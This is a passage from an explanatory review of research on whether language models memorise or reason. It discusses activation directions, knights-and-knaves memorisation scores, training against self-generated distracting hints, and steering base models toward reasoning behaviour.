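The two groups of questions differ in vocabulary as well as in whether they require reasoning, since one is full of prices and quantities and the other of names and places. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a single direction sorted 99.75% of the questions correctly, matching the accuracy of a classifier that used all 1,024 activations. But a classifier given only which words each question contained sorted 96% correctly. The direction may therefore reflect the subject or style of a question as much as the way the model solves it.

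Nabi also compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is trained to favor the successful ones. A single direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.453 across the layers and fell as low as 0.17. A measured direction can therefore become unreliable after more training, which matters for methods that keep it fixed while a model learns.

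These results do not contradict the steering experiment. Nabi tested one small model without intervening in its activations, while Hong and colleagues did intervene and changed accuracy. The two studies show that moving a model along this direction affects its accuracy, but not that the direction separates reasoning from memory. A more direct test would use pairs of an original puzzle and its variant, which share nearly all their words. If models were in a more recall-like state on the variants they failed than on the ones they solved, the subject of the question could not explain the difference.

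### Knights and knaves

The largest uncertainty in most of these studies is what the model saw in training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) reduced it in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* by training models on puzzles they generated themselves. (A different Xie's group edited numbers in syntax trees.) In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had called another knight a knave, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave, and Ann is a knight because her statement is true.

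If Bob says instead that at least one of them is a knave, the solution reverses. Ann cannot be a knight, because Bob would then be a knave telling the truth. So Ann is the knave and Bob the knight. The method is the same, but anyone who had memorised the first solution would get both people wrong. Xie and colleagues generated edits of this kind automatically and used them to define a memorisation score:

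score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the edit) / all puzzles.

A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 40 of those after the edit, scores 0.5. Ordinary mistakes also raise the score. If a model solves each version independently with probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A score well above that is hard to explain without memorisation.

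The researchers trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of a given size, from two people to eight. After training, the models scored about 0.5 on eight-person puzzles from their training set, so they had memorised many of them. They did worse after edits to a puzzle's logic than after most kinds of edits to its wording.

Accuracy was almost zero for one exceptional change of wording, in which the puzzle stated that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. A model that had learned the ordinary method should have needed only one more step, swapping the labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with good characters. The training puzzles also never required the models to read the definition. Under either explanation, the models seem to have failed to recognize the reversal.

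The same models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size usually raised accuracy on other sizes, both larger and smaller. As training went on, the models memorised more puzzles in total, but they failed the edited versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles they had solved.

After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before, and about 90% of those with four or five people. Guessing eight roles at random succeeds once in 256 tries. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so the model could not have stored the ones in the test. If its errors were independent, it was right about each person's role roughly 92% of the time. It had learned a fairly good procedure from answers alone. Adding worked steps to the training data generally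 raised its accuracy further.

Two further experiments are less convincing. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, which the researchers attribute to the roles that were still right. But if they chose the number of wrong roles uniformly from one to five, as their description suggests, the answers to five-person puzzles had an average of three wrong roles, more than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. The model may have learned the form of the answers or something about the puzzles' structure, but it could hardly have learned the correct roles. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong.

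In the other experiment, a simple classifier used Llama's activations to tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones, with near-perfect accuracy at the middle layers. But the researchers fitted and scored it on the same 400 statements, and with 4,096 activations for each statement, a flexible enough classifier could fit even random labels. The classifier did much worse on the model before training, which is stronger evidence.

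Memorisation and a working method can thus develop together in the same model, so a high memorisation score does not show that the model lacks the method. Xie and colleagues tried to predict which puzzles a model would solve only in their original form. Predictions from features of the text scored between 0.63 and 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, and predictions from Llama's activations reached 0.70. The text of a puzzle is therefore only a weak indicator of whether these models rely on memory or method.

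### Training against self-written distractions

If models fail variants because something in the text misleads them, practice with misleading text should help. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, had a single model write its own. For each mathematics problem, the model makes eight attempts, writes two misleading hints, and makes eight more attempts with each hint in the prompt. Training rewards correct solutions in both conditions. It rewards a hint by

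share of attempts solved without the hint − share solved with it.

If the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts without a hint and three of eight with it, the reward for the hint is 0.5. The reward is zero if the model already fails the problem without the hint, so it favours hints that make the model fail problems it can otherwise solve.

One problem defines f(n) by reading the digits of n in the smallest base that allows them. For 72 this is base 8, so f(72) = 7 × 8 + 2 = 58. The task is to count the numbers below 1,000 for which f(n) = n. The hint suggested counting numbers made only of the digits 0, 1 and 2. One attempt rejected this and reached the right answer, 279, by counting the 271 numbers that contain a 9 and the single digits from 1 to 8. Another answered 271. The researchers classify that attempt as misled by the hint, but its error looks more like an ordinary mistake,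 because it left out the eight single digits and did not count the numbers the hint proposed.

Training with distractions raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints from 47.8% to 58.0%. Standard reinforcement learning with the same training budget reached 52.1% or 53.7%, depending on the method, so the distractions account for 4 to 6 of the 10 points. They added a similar amount for two other models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters.

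The next table shows how far the gain carried over to other edits. The SAGE method gives the model helpful hints during training instead of misleading ones.

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | After SAGE | After Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb, simple edits | 93.9 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| MATH-Perturb, hard edits | 73.9 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| Loss from distractors, grade-school problems | 2.96 | 4.34 | 3.05 |
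| Loss from distractors, MMLU (academic subjects) | 9.39 | 7.54 | 4.91 |
| Loss from distractors, OpenBookQA (school science) | 19.03 | 19.62 | 16.21 |

(The first two rows give accuracy in per cent. In the others, lower is better.)

The hard edits in MATH-Perturb make the known solution fail. After training, the model solved about 15 more of these 279 problems, but its accuracy on the simple edits also rose, so the gap narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.3 points. The model seems to have become better at mathematics in general, with little specific improvement at noticing when an old method no longer applies. Losses from distractors nearly halved on MMLU but did not change on grade-school problems, which are closest to GSM-NoOp, perhaps because those losses were already small. The published comparison leaves out standard reinforcement learning with the same budget, so it cannot show how much of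 the carry-over came from the distractors.

Training on distracting hints helped most when the model rewrote the hints as it improved. Fixed hints helped less, whether the model had written them in advance or they came from the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash. The share of training steps in which the model's own fixed hints lowered its accuracy by more than five points fell from 8.7% in the first half of training to 3.9% in the second, while the share for evolving hints rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. The model evidently learned to handle particular hints fairly quickly, but new ones could still mislead it. Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 3.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 5.2.

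### A new method or better use of an old one?

A model that improves with training may have learned a new method or become better at choosing among methods it already had. In the knights-and-knaves experiments, the rise from almost nothing to 52% on eight-person puzzles suggests a new method, or at least a large extension of a weak one. The small Llama trained on GSM-DC problems with distractors seems to have improved at selection, because it learned to leave out irrelevant facts but still failed most of the longer problems. The Llama trained on the Alice problem falls between the two, because its method still worked when the name changed but not when the family was described differently. The *Seirênes* result is harder to classify, because ignoring a bad hint is a matter of selection, but the model also improved on problems without hints. Comparing one attempt by the trained model with many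 attempts by the untrained one would help. If the untrained model occasionally solved the same problems, training mostly made an existing method more reliable.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the distinction more directly. They tried to turn a base model, the ordinary model from which a reasoning model is made, into a reasoning model without retraining it. They sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a direction that made the base model write such a sentence. The base model then solved problems with the reasoning model running beside it. Whenever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add.

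In four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering about 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model. In four models that learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, steering recovered 11%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while imitation teaches it new steps.

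The 76% probably overstates the role of timing, because the reasoning model helped considerably by marking every place where it would have written something else, and the researchers fitted the directions to its choices. The four models trained by reinforcement learning also came from one project and the four trained by imitation from another, so something other than the type of training could explain part of the difference.

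*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction calculated from a base model's activations made the reasoning model go back and reconsider its work, but did not have this effect on the base model. The base model represented something relevant without using it for that purpose. Whether this was a method the model had but did not use, or an ingredient of a method it did not yet have, is partly a matter of definition.

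Checking a result at the right time also differs from identifying which problem has been posed. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B wrote more working and detected the puzzles' altered conditions more often, but then explained them away. Neither of these two studies tested edited problems. Running the hybrid model on trivialised puzzles would show whether the timing learned through reinforcement learning helps a model detect an edit or makes it more likely to explain one away.
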